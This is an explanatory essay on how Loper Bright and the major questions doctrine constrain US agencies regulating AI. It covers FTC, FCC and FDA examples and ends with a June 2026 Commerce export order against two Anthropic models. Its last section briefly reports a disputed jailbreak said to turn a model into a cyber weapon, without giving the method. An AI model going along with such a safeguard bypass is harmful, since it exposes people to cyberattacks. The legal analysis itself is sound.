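# Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine as limits on US AI regulation

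## How courts decide whether an agency has the power it claims

A US federal agency can issue a binding rule only where Congress has delegated that power by statute. A company or state harmed by a rule can ask a court to set it aside on the ground that the agency lacked authority. Two lines of Supreme Court decisions govern how courts handle these challenges. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) and related cases, the Court required clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary claims of executive power, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine.

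Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine set general rules of administrative law that grew out of disputes over power plants, student loans and herring fishing. They matter for artificial intelligence because Congress has enacted no general AI statute. An agency that wants to regulate AI must find its authority in a law written for another purpose, often decades ago, and many commentators conclude that broad regulation will need a new law. How far they are right depends on what each test requires.

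### Chevron and its end

For forty years courts followed *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Owners needed a permit with demanding requirements to build or alter a large source of pollution. The EPA had decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so an owner could add a boiler without the permit as long as the factory's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group argued that each piece of equipment was a source, and Congress had not settled the question.

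The Court sided with the EPA and set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if so, Congress's answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked only "whether the agency's answer is based on a permissible construction of the statute". The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) attributes the case's fame to this second step, because a judge who answered yes had to accept the agency's reading even if another seemed better. The test rested on a presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a law, it wants the agency that administers the law, not a court, to fill it. In practice, an agency needed only a reasonable reading to win, and a new administration could replace one reasonable reading with another.

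*Loper Bright* began as a dispute over a fee for fishing boats. A 1976 fisheries law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry observers who monitor the catch, and it makes certain fleets pay for them. The Atlantic herring fleet is not one of those fleets, but in 2020 the Service told herring boats to pay anyway, at a cost that it put at up to $710 a day. Fishing companies sued, and the lower courts upheld the fee under Chevron, as CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) recounts. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Chevron deference should survive. On June 28, 2024, it overruled Chevron and sent the fee dispute back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay for the observers. The vote was 6-3 in a companion case and 6-2 in *Loper Bright*, which, National Review notes, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson sat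 out.

Chief Justice John Roberts rested the decision on one sentence of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 706 says that the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts reasoned that deciding a question means exercising one's own judgment about it, and that Chevron had forced judges to set aside the answer they would have reached themselves. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he also rejected the old presumption that every ambiguity is a silent grant of power to an agency, since ambiguity often arises because Congress did not foresee a problem or could not agree on an answer. In his view, even a statute that is hard to read has a single best reading, and the court's task is to find it.

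Some dispute that the APA settles the matter. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, told the Court on behalf of administrative law scholars that section 706 is ambiguous about deference. On this view, a judge can "decide" a legal question by deciding that the agency's answer lies within the permitted range. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, also found section 706 inconclusive, and argued that Congress would usually rather have experts than judges fill the gaps in a technical statute. Their reading of the 1946 text has some force, but the majority rejected it. As CAELP points out, the holding rests on the APA and not on the Constitution, so Congress could, at least in principle, restore deference by amending the Act. Justice Clarence Thomas would presumably object, since he wrote separately that Chevron also violated the separation of powers.

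### What Loper Bright left standing

Overruling *Chevron* did not undo the decisions courts had reached under it. Roberts wrote that earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself, remain binding precedent, and that a ruling's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to reopen it.

Agencies can still try to persuade a court that their reading of a statute is right. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court gives that reading weight according to how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how sound its reasoning is and how consistently it has held the view. An interpretation adopted soon after the statute passed, and kept since, carries more weight than one announced recently. This weight never binds the court, so a judge who finds the agency's argument well informed but wrong must rule against it.

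Under the APA, courts must review an agency's factual findings and policy choices leniently. Whether a chemical causes cancer at a given dose is a question of fact, and whether to phase it out over three years or five is a choice of policy. For both, courts ask whether the agency had adequate evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, and they do not substitute their own preference. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts now use their independent judgment instead of Chevron, but that independence covers only the meaning of the statute.

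The broadest exception applies when the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress may direct an agency to define a term by regulation or work out the details of a scheme, or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Roberts acknowledged all of these as legitimate delegations. The court then decides for itself how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. Suppose that a statute lets an agency set "reasonable" safety conditions for a class of machines. A judge decides without deference whether a product belongs to the class and whether a demand is a safety condition. If several conditions would be reasonable, the agency chooses which to impose.

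The line between a vague word and one that grants discretion is not sharp, and lower courts will draw it case by case. Still, after 2024, an agency whose statute contains words granting discretion has a much stronger claim to its power than an agency that relies on a gap in its statute.

### West Virginia, Nebraska and the three triggers

The Court applied the major questions doctrine before a majority of the justices first invoked it by name in *West Virginia*. In 2000, for example, the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco, even though nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug fairly well.

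The dispute concerned the Clean Power Plan, which the EPA issued in 2015 to cut carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act lets the agency set emission limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction", and for decades the EPA had taken this to mean equipment or practices that make an individual plant run cleaner. The Plan also included "generation shifting" in the best system. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), some plants would have had to produce less electricity, switch to cleaner sources or buy power from them. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. The Plan never took effect, because the Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration later repealed it, but the justices still ruled 6-3 that the EPA lacked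 the power it claimed. Shifting the whole grid away from coal is a "system" in the dictionary sense, but Roberts wrote that for a claim of such size the agency needed "clear congressional authorization", not merely a plausible basis in the text.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a student aid law that allowed the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs during a national emergency. The Biden administration, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, invoked the law to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Earlier secretaries had used the same words to make modest adjustments, such as extending a deadline. The Court held, again 6-3, that the words, read in their ordinary sense, did not authorize mass cancellation, and added that the major questions doctrine supported the same conclusion.

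In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity draws three triggers from these cases, all of which he says must be present. The power must be unheralded, meaning that the agency has not found it in the statute before. It must transform the agency's role, as generation shifting would have turned an environmental regulator into an energy regulator. It must also have vast economic and political significance. Justice Neil Gorsuch had proposed a looser test in a *West Virginia* concurrence, under which either political significance or private costs in the billions of dollars would be enough, and some lower courts have followed it. The difference is large in practice because many ordinary rules cost billions in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

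A rule's size alone does not make it unlawful. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the health department require COVID-19 vaccination for millions of workers at healthcare facilities under a general power over health and safety that does not mention vaccines. On the same day, it blocked a vaccination rule from the workplace safety agency that covered 84 million people. The health department was used to regulating infection control in hospitals, while the workplace safety agency had never adopted a broad public health measure in its 50-year history.

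### The tariff case

The Court's latest and longest treatment of the major questions doctrine is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. He cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which allows a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate ... importation". The Court held 6-3 that this power does not include tariffs, though the six justices in the majority did not agree on why.

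Roberts, with Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine. No President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in nearly fifty years. When Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words like "duty" and attaches limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day limit. The government had also told the Court that trade agreements worth $15 trillion could depend on the tariffs, far more than the $430 billion at issue in *Nebraska*.

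Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She observed that IEEPA lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible powers, and that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. Congress never uses "regulate" to mean "tax" anywhere else in federal law. All six justices joined the part of the Roberts opinion that reads the statute in this ordinary way, so the result does not depend on the doctrine.

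Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, with Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito, on two independent grounds. First, he argued that Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough. President Nixon had successfully defended a 10% import surcharge in court under identical words in an earlier statute, and Congress copied those words into IEEPA two years later. Second, Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. He said Congress deliberately writes broad statutes in that field because events abroad are hard to predict. He added that the Court had never before used the doctrine against a foreign affairs statute.

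The replies to the second ground were narrow. Roberts stressed that only Congress has the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, as the government had conceded, and declined to discuss "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch partly agreed with the dissent, accepting that the doctrine may apply with less force where the Constitution gives the President his own authority over the subject. Kagan's group, which found the doctrine unnecessary, did not address the exception. So three justices would exempt foreign affairs altogether, three refused to exempt tariffs, and three expressed no view. The Court has left open whether the doctrine applies to other statutes that touch on national security, including those on export controls.

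### A rule of clarity or a guide to meaning

Gorsuch and Barrett joined the Roberts opinion in full but argued with each other about what it meant. *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power* (Amar and Mazzone, 2026) suggests that the justices' exchange over the doctrine may prove the most lasting part of the ruling.

Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule. A court facing an extraordinary claim of delegated power must reject it unless Congress granted the power in specific terms, even if the statute's general words would naturally cover it. In his view, the rule protects the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress and is very old. He cites a 1786 English case about a company of knife makers with broad powers to regulate its members. The company had seized some badly made forks, and the judges held that Parliament had to grant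 such an unusual power in express words. Gorsuch also defends the rule on practical grounds, because if a court wrongly reads a statute to give a President some power, Congress can take it back only by passing a law that the same President may veto.

Barrett thinks that a judge who passes over the most natural reading of a statute is making policy rather than interpreting. She treats the major questions doctrine as part of reading words in context. In *Nebraska*, she gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days has followed the literal words, but anyone who knows the situation would understand that the trip exceeds the instruction. Similarly, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress expects Congress to make the largest decisions itself, and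 is slow to read a vague phrase as giving such a decision to an agency. But clues short of an explicit statement can overcome that expectation.

Gorsuch answered that the babysitter example works only because she is an agent spending someone else's money, and agents need clear permission for unusual acts. If one parent left the children with the other, the same trip would be fine. He seems right about the example, and Barrett concedes part of his point, since she counts background legal conventions and the structure of the Constitution as context. She says the two may disagree only about how much clarity is enough. That difference still matters in one kind of case, where the agency has the better reading of a general statute and the stakes are enormous, because the agency would win under Barrett's approach but lose under Gorsuch's.

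Sarinsky counts at least five votes on the Court, and plausibly eight, for treating the major questions doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best reading. The five are Roberts, Barrett, Kagan and the two justices aligned with Kagan. Roberts repeatedly quoted Barrett's *Nebraska* concurrence and cited none of Gorsuch's opinions on the doctrine, while Kagan's group would use only ordinary interpretation. Sarinsky tentatively adds the three dissenters to reach eight.

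The count of eight justices is hard to reconcile with Kavanaugh's dissent, which describes the doctrine as distinct from routine interpretation and as a thumb on the scale that makes a difference only when the executive's reading would otherwise prevail. That view is much closer to Gorsuch's. The count of five is better supported but odd, because three of the five reject the doctrine, and Kagan described the Roberts test as a demand for a clear statement. If the dissenters side with Gorsuch in a domestic case, Roberts will have the deciding vote, and his opinions contain language that supports both sides.

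Ronald Levin of Washington University goes further than Sarinsky in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He calls Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best" and expects the doctrine to matter less in future than once seemed likely. Lawfare points out that Barrett's version is harder than Gorsuch's to use in forecasting a case, because it weighs the whole context.

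### Two different questions

Under *Loper Bright*, a court decides what a statute means without favoring or disfavoring the agency's reading. If that reading is the best one, the agency wins, however old or general the statute's words are. Under the major questions doctrine, at least as Gorsuch and Kavanaugh describe it, the court also considers how clearly Congress granted the power. An agency can then lose even with the better reading of a general phrase, because the phrase is not clear enough to authorize what the agency wants to do. On Barrett's version, clarity is largely part of the question of meaning, and the court treats the size of the claimed power as further evidence of what the statute means.

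The tests also differ in reach. *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, which applies to agencies, whereas the Roberts group in *Learning Resources* applied the major questions doctrine to the President directly. Gorsuch observed that *Chevron* had led courts toward finding delegated power in unclear statutes while the major questions doctrine led them away from it, often in the same cases. Since *Chevron* was overruled in 2024, only the major questions doctrine still has its effect. In an ordinary dispute over an unclear statute, an agency now has no advantage over its challenger, and it is at a disadvantage once a court finds the three triggers.

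## What the two tests do to AI rules under existing statutes

Many commentators combine the two tests into one argument for a new AI law. It has three premises:

1. No existing statute expressly gives an agency general power over AI.
2. Courts no longer defer to an agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new technology.
3. A broad AI rule would raise a major question, so an agency would need clear authorization from Congress to issue it.

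Congress must act first. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reached this conclusion on the day of the *Loper Bright* decision, in *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024).

The most detailed analysis, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), considers a licensing regime in which developers would need government approval to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), publish it or sell access to it. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that such a regime would raise a major question, and point to private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. They found no agency that already has the power to impose one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write technical standards but cannot enforce them. The Federal Aviation Administration may regulate AI in aircraft, and the Food and Drug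 Administration may regulate it in medical devices, but neither can restrict a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

Mark and Scher also examine the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden cited in a 2023 order that made developers report on their largest training runs. They read the Act as a tool for securing military supplies. Some of its powers concern scarce materials, but anyone who has a model can copy it. They therefore doubt that the Act could support a ban on releasing a model, though they concede that nobody challenged Biden's order in court before its repeal.

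In Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) argued that "nobody knows" which rules a court will find extraordinary. At the FCC, they had often told companies that precedent was against them, and the companies had always replied that their case was extraordinary. They expected AI developers to make the same argument, even if Congress created a new digital regulator to oversee them. They also feared that a judge might find a major question if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to enforce the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House.

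In *The Artificial Intelligence Angle*, Kelley and Malaver-Reyes (2024) think *Loper Bright* may limit what federal agencies can achieve through guidance on employers' use of AI. But some of that guidance never had much legal force. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cannot issue binding rules under the main federal law against job discrimination, so its views on hiring software did not bind courts under *Chevron* either. The law applies to an employer whose software rejects applicants because of their race, whether or not the Commission has issued guidance on such software.

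### A license for frontier models and a suit over a false claim

The FTC is a useful test case because its main statute is old and broad. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", wording that dates from 1938 and mentions no particular technology. Suppose the FTC declares it unfair to release a frontier model without a license, and grants licenses only to developers whose models pass safety tests.

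Under *Loper Bright*, a court would first ask whether the best reading of the statute lets the FTC adopt a licensing rule for frontier models. The FTC could argue that in 1975 Congress gave it express power to define unfair practices by rule and to include requirements that prevent them, which is a delegation of the kind Roberts accepted. But in 1994 Congress defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which they cannot reasonably avoid and which no benefit outweighs. A licensing rule would forbid the release of every frontier model, dangerous or harmless, until the developer had satisfied the agency. A judge would decide without deference whether releasing an untested model is a "practice" that is likely to injure consumers, and would probably conclude that it is not.

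The major questions doctrine makes the FTC's position much worse. The FTC has never used section 5 to require a license before a company may sell a product, so the power would be unheralded. The rule would turn an agency that mostly pursues sellers for bad conduct into one that decides which AI models the public may have, in an industry of enormous economic importance. When Congress wants a licensing regime, it usually sets out the details in statute, as it did for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, the three systems Mark and Scher take as models. Gorsuch would reject the rule because section 5 does not clearly authorize it. Barrett would very likely reach the same result by asking what a reasonable reader expects a consumer protection law to contain.

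When the FTC sues a company for falsely advertising what its AI can do, it does not need courts to defer to its reading of "deceptive," because a false claim about a product is deceptive on any reading. In 2024 it brought such a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" and later settled for $193,000. The FTC has brought similar cases for decades, and each order binds one firm. The dispute is mostly about what the advertisement promised and what the product could do.

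Many possible rules lie between these two. In August 2024, for example, the FTC used its 1975 rulemaking power to ban fake consumer reviews, including AI-written ones. A rule requiring companies to have evidence for their claims about AI products would be similar, since it would prohibit a familiar kind of deception about a new product.

A closer precedent for the license is the FTC's 2024 rule against nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival. The rule relied on a neighboring phrase in section 5, "unfair methods of competition". Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, cites two district court decisions on the rule from 2024. A Pennsylvania court sided with the FTC in July, and a Texas court set the rule aside in August. The FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. Both courts used their own judgment to interpret the same text, so even a confident forecast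 about the license should leave room for error.

### What the end of deference has changed

A month before the *Loper Bright* decision, *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) explained how the loss of deference would affect old statutes. One such statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that motors of one to three horsepower were not small. A court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it deferred to the department. Without *Chevron*, the court would have had to decide for itself whether those motors were small.

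Bullock expected AI rules to be hurt more than most because laws that predate a technology have many gaps in how they cover it, and courts had deferred to agencies most readily on fast-changing technical subjects. Bullock was writing about what might happen, before the justices had ruled, and the size of the effect was uncertain. The reasoning still supports the premise about deference.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expected the effects of overruling *Chevron* to take years to appear and thought they might be smaller than some had forecast. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published within days of the decision, Ball pointed out that the Supreme Court had not used *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016.

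This is right about the Supreme Court, but most challenges to agencies end in lower courts. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts applied the doctrine to 77% of them, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when it was applied. Part of that gap may be because judges turned to *Chevron* when they already found an agency's reading plausible. The study also ends before 2016, but the net neutrality dispute shows that courts were still using *Chevron* to decide important technology cases in 2019.

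Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Under a 1996 law, the FCC can impose them on a "telecommunications service", which transmits a user's information unchanged, but not on an "information service", which offers a capability for acquiring, storing or processing information. For almost twenty years the FCC classified internet access as an information service. It changed the classification to telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2018 and changed it back to telecommunications service in 2024. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders under *Chevron*, although they contradicted each other.

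After *Chevron* was overruled, a different court, the Sixth Circuit, reviewed the 2024 order. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three judges held that internet providers offer an information service, because they give customers the capability to retrieve and use information and are more than a "dumb pipe" for data. The FCC therefore lacked the power it claimed. An earlier panel, which suspended the order during the case, thought the order probably raised a major question. As Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes, the final opinion did not reach that issue, because the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

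The judges wrote that *Loper Bright* allowed them to "end the FCC's vacillations". The same would apply to an agency that tried to fit AI into an old statutory category. Once a court has found the best reading of a statute, a new administration cannot simply adopt another, whether the court's reading favors regulation or forbids it.

In March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on laboratory-developed tests, medical tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. The FDA had classed the tests as medical "devices". The court read "devices" to mean physical articles, and treated testing as a professional service that Congress had placed under another law. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) counts the ruling among the first on an FDA rule since *Loper Bright* and says lawyers widely expected it.

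The FDA has a much stronger claim over an AI program that reads X-rays than it had over laboratory tests, even though software is not a physical article either. In 2016 Congress amended the definition of a device to exclude certain kinds of medical software, which would have been pointless if no software counted as a device.

The FCC has had a stronger legal basis for regulating AI robocalls. A 1991 law restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" and lets people who receive illegal ones sue for at least $500 per call. In February 2024, weeks after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". For years, many courts had treated such FCC rulings as binding in private lawsuits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025), a case about faxed advertisements, the Supreme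 Court held that district courts must instead interpret the law for themselves and give the FCC's view only appropriate respect.

A company sued over a cloned voice can now argue that the FCC was wrong to call the voice "artificial." That argument would be hard to win, because the word describes a synthetic voice about as well as any could. Craig also found that, after *Loper Bright*, several courts kept an older FCC reading of the same law, under which people with cell phones can count as "residential" telephone subscribers. That reading is less natural than the one about cloned voices. Courts no longer defer to agencies, but this does little harm to an agency whose reading is plainly the best.

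### How often agencies win

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 lower court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They counted a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 57% of the cases, compared with 70% or more in studies of the *Chevron* years. The results varied a great deal with the way the court resolved the case:

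| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The court found the text unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The court found that the statute grants discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear term | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

The 16 wins in 18 cases suggest that agencies with discretion are fairly safe, but the figure calls for some caution because the same judges decide both whether an agency had discretion and whether it wins. They may be more inclined to find that Congress granted discretion, rather than that the text is clear, when they agree with the agency. Goodwin and Holm mention several terms that courts could have read as granting discretion but did not.

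Commentators also disagree about what the fall in the win rate means. Goodwin and Holm write for the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed *Chevron*, replies in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the drop shows how often deference had let agencies exceed their powers. The numbers fit either view. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, warns that many obstacles make it hard to infer the effect of deference from win rates. One likely obstacle is that agencies and challengers both adapt. If agencies write more cautious rules because they expect less deference, their win rate could recover even though the law had become stricter.

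Craig's comparison of rules with individual orders may be the most relevant to AI. In the first six months after *Loper Bright*, courts blocked, struck down or sent back new rules in 31 of 37 direct challenges. Over the same period, they fully upheld 54 of 76 agency orders, which include permits and enforcement actions against particular companies. Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway, and six months is a short time. Still, the pattern fits the two FTC examples, where the general rule is at legal risk and the single case is not.

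### Where the argument holds

One reply to the argument is that many statutes expressly grant agencies discretion. Mark MacCarthy, in a contribution to Malamud and Kerry's *Around the halls* (2024), called the end of *Chevron* "not the disaster some feared", because courts will still accept an agency's reasonable choices within a clear delegation. Joe Mazzarella goes further, arguing that *Loper Bright* does little to hinder AI regulation, according to McCarter & English's *The Loper Decision* (2024), though Mazzarella too wants Congress to be more explicit. Some existing laws are already explicit enough in their own fields. The Transportation Department, for example, must set standards that meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and that duty covers a car whether a person or a computer drives it.

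Even when Congress expressly tells an agency to make rules, courts will enforce limits on the agency's authority. In 2021 Congress told the FCC to make rules against "digital discrimination" in broadband access. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently struck down the resulting rule because it exceeded the FCC's authority, according to Unwritten Law's *How Loper Bright Is Changing the Courts* (2026), a podcast from a group that litigates against agencies.

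More importantly, the grants of discretion are all tied to a field such as cars, medicine or aviation. They show that agencies can regulate many uses of AI, but they do not refute the argument's first premise, which was about general power. That premise covers only domestic regulation, since the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models rested on export controls.

The premise that a broad AI rule is a major question also holds, mainly because it is limited to broad rules. Most AI rules that agencies have considered are sectoral. A health department rule requiring hospitals to check the accuracy of diagnostic software would be close to the vaccination rule for healthcare workers that the Court allowed in *Biden v. Missouri*. Such a rule could be expensive without changing what kind of regulator the department is.

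Sectoral rules are at risk because courts do not agree on the test. Monast (2023), in *Emerging Technology Governance in the Shadow of the Major Questions Doctrine*, calls the doctrine "poorly defined" and potentially boundless. A lower court that follows Gorsuch's looser version could find a major question in costs of a few billion dollars, which a rule for a single industry might well impose. The Brookings paper is therefore right to worry about unpredictability, but it seems to exaggerate the threat to FTC enforcement. If a company publicly promises to test its models and then does not, the FTC can treat the broken promise as ordinary deception.

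The argument is strongest for rules on the models themselves. The same model may be used to write advertisements, help design a drug and assist a criminal, so its most serious risks may not fall within any one agency's field. A regulator that wants to test a model before release needs power over its development, which Mark and Scher could not find in any domestic statute.

Ball worried that agencies without such power would pressure companies through "soft law", meaning guidance, recommendations and private requests that avoid formal rulemaking. Biden's 2023 order already had developers describing their training runs and safety practices to the Commerce Department. Ball supported basic reporting and thought the Defense Production Act allowed it, but asked what would happen if an official then told a company to wait until after an election to release a model. Only the company would have standing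 to sue, and Ball was not sure what legal claim it could bring.

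## National-security powers and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

It is harder to argue that the government needs a new AI law when it acts in the name of national security. Congress tends to write security statutes in broad terms, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign threats. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

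The Biden administration was the first to use a security statute on frontier models. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order permanent. Developers would have had to report every quarter on training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. BIS cited as its authority the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries that matter to national defense. Critics objected that a standing duty to report on commercial software went well beyond an Act meant for military supplies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

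That rule would have required only information. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different statute, and two models went off the market as a result.

### Why export controls are hard to challenge

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports of civilian technology with military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published rules and lists. It can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a license for a given export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a public rule.

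Most agencies must invite public comment before they impose a binding rule, and must then defend it in court under the APA. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, however, export-control functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" a list of APA provisions, with two narrow exceptions. The list includes the notice-and-comment procedure and sections 701 to 706, which govern judicial review. Roberts based *Loper Bright* on section 706, so a company that objects to an export control cannot use the APA to ask a judge for the best reading of ECRA.

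The company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but that is much harder to show. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese spinning mill challenged Commerce's decision to add it to the Entity List over forced labor. Foreign parties on that list generally may not receive American exports. The mill pointed out that ECRA's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the mill had to show a violation of a "clear and mandatory" limit, not just an ordinary mistake in reading the statute. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

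Katsas described this standard as more favorable to the agency than *Chevron*, and he deferred further because the case concerned foreign affairs. He also quoted an earlier opinion that compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*. Officials who control exports therefore still receive more deference than domestic regulators had under *Chevron* before *Loper Bright* ended it.

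Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees a potential threat to the bureau's expansive use of the term "national security" but expects courts to uphold that use. Moloney advises officials to give facts and cite specific parts of ECRA when they list a company. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, is more critical, arguing that the best reading of ECRA is narrower than the bureau's, partly because Congress wrote that unilateral US controls should protect "specific" interests. But Teter calls domestic lawsuits against the broadest rules "relative long shots".

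Judges do not accept every claim about security. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and in August a California judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided D.C. Circuit panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, and the company has asked for reconsideration (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). These disputes did not arise under ECRA, but they suggest a way around its limits on judicial review. Section 4821 exempts ECRA actions from the APA but not from the Constitution, so a company with evidence of retaliation may do better than one that disputes a definition.

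### From the June 12 letter to the restoration

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a license before it could give any foreign national access to them. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

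He did cite two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA** provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations**, the rules BIS issues under ECRA, covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for such an item.

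The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second choice odd because Lutnick restricted access for people from every country and identified no military-intelligence use.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had reportedly found in Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

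Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

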